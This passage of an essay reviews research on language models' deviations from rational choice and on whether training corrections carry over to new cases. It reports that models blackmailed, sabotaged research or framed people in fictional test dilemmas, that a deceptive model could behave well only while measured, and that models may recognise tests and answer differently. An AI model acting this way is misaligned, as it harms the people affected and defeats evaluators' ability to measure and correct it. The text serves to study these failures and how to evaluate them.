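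*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the finding about length. It accepts the correlation but suggests that it comes from the questions, since a long chain of reasoning may support more of the possible answers than a short one, whichever model produces it. This weakens the claim that long reasoning makes a model erratic, but anyone who gives a model long tasks should still expect failures that vary. The arithmetic of the measure can't explain the rise on coding tests, because if longer tasks fail more often, that alone would lower error-incoherence. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues separately that the measure combines failures with different causes, which would need different remedies.

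RobertM also complains that the paper leaves out models that deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein answers that deception would count as bias, because such a model consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. Deception does fit the definition of bias, but the experiments could miss a model that behaved well whenever someone was measuring it, because its deception would add nothing to the measured bias.

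### Whether a correction carries over to new cases

Developers could try to train a deviation away by asking a model about the two gambles in separate conversations and rewarding it for treating equal final sums alike. The model would probably learn to do so, but it is less clear whether it would also become consistent about insurance, salaries or delayed rewards.

The nearest evidence concerns moral rather than rational conduct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did the right thing:

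| Further training | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct and the ethical reasons for it | about 3% |
| The same with reasons, on nearly three times as much text | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing a dilemma but never faced one itself, produced equally good test results and also improved the results of an audit. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was trained on cases like those in the test and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

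By analogy, training a model on rewritten Linda problems might correct its answers to those problems and little else. It might improve more broadly if it were trained on varied cases in which it explains to someone why a conjunction can't be more probable than its parts. But Bini and colleagues' four-step recipe was also an explanation, and it didn't help when given only in the prompt. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of training on deviations from rational choice.

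Kutasov and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on how imitated behaviour responds to new training data. They concluded that Claude misbehaved mainly because its safety training contained few tasks that involved using tools, so it acted as pretraining had taught it to expect AI characters to act, probably through science fiction. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none written about blackmail or the other test scenarios, reduced misbehaviour significantly. With more stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The imitation reading predicts that changing the training text will change behaviour, whereas an error caused by limited ability should not respond to stories in this way.

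### Famous problems and suspected tests

A deviation can seem to disappear because a model recognizes the question, as GPT-4-Turbo apparently did when Mukherjee and Chang gave it the Linda problem. All four large models that Bini and colleagues tested gave the rational answer to the conjunction problem in every run, possibly only because they were familiar with it. Knipper and colleagues' new scenarios make it unlikely that recognition explains the whole improvement in beliefs, but they did not include new versions of the conjunction problem.

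Kutasov and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. No one can do the same for problems from the 1970s. Changing the names and numbers isn't enough, because the form of the problem is just as well known. Researchers need to use problems that apply the same rule in a different form and report the gap between a model's scores on the old and new versions.

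A capable model may also detect that it is being tested, even if the question is new to it. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report released with the model, describes pre-release safety evaluations in which the model's output said that it suspected a test. Nobody knows how often this happens in tests of rationality, but a prompt with two labelled gambles and a request for a confidence score looks more like a psychology experiment than anything a customer would write.

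If a model infers that it is being tested, the results could be biased in either direction. It may give the textbook answer if it takes the prompt for an exam, or the human answer if it takes the prompt for a study that uses it as a stand-in for human participants. This bias was probably small for the models of 2023 and 2024, since even an explicit instruction to act as a rational or an ordinary investor changed few of their answers. Newer models may respond more strongly to such cues.

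Researchers could reduce the problem by studying decisions that a model makes while doing other work. For example, an agent managing a project could start one task with a budget of 1,000 and choose between gains, then start another with 2,000 and choose between losses, with the same possible final balances in both. The researchers would compare its recorded choices with its answers to the two gambles in the questionnaire. If its answers are consistent but its choices at work still depend on whether the options are presented as gains or losses, training has removed the deviation only for the kind of question that examiners ask.
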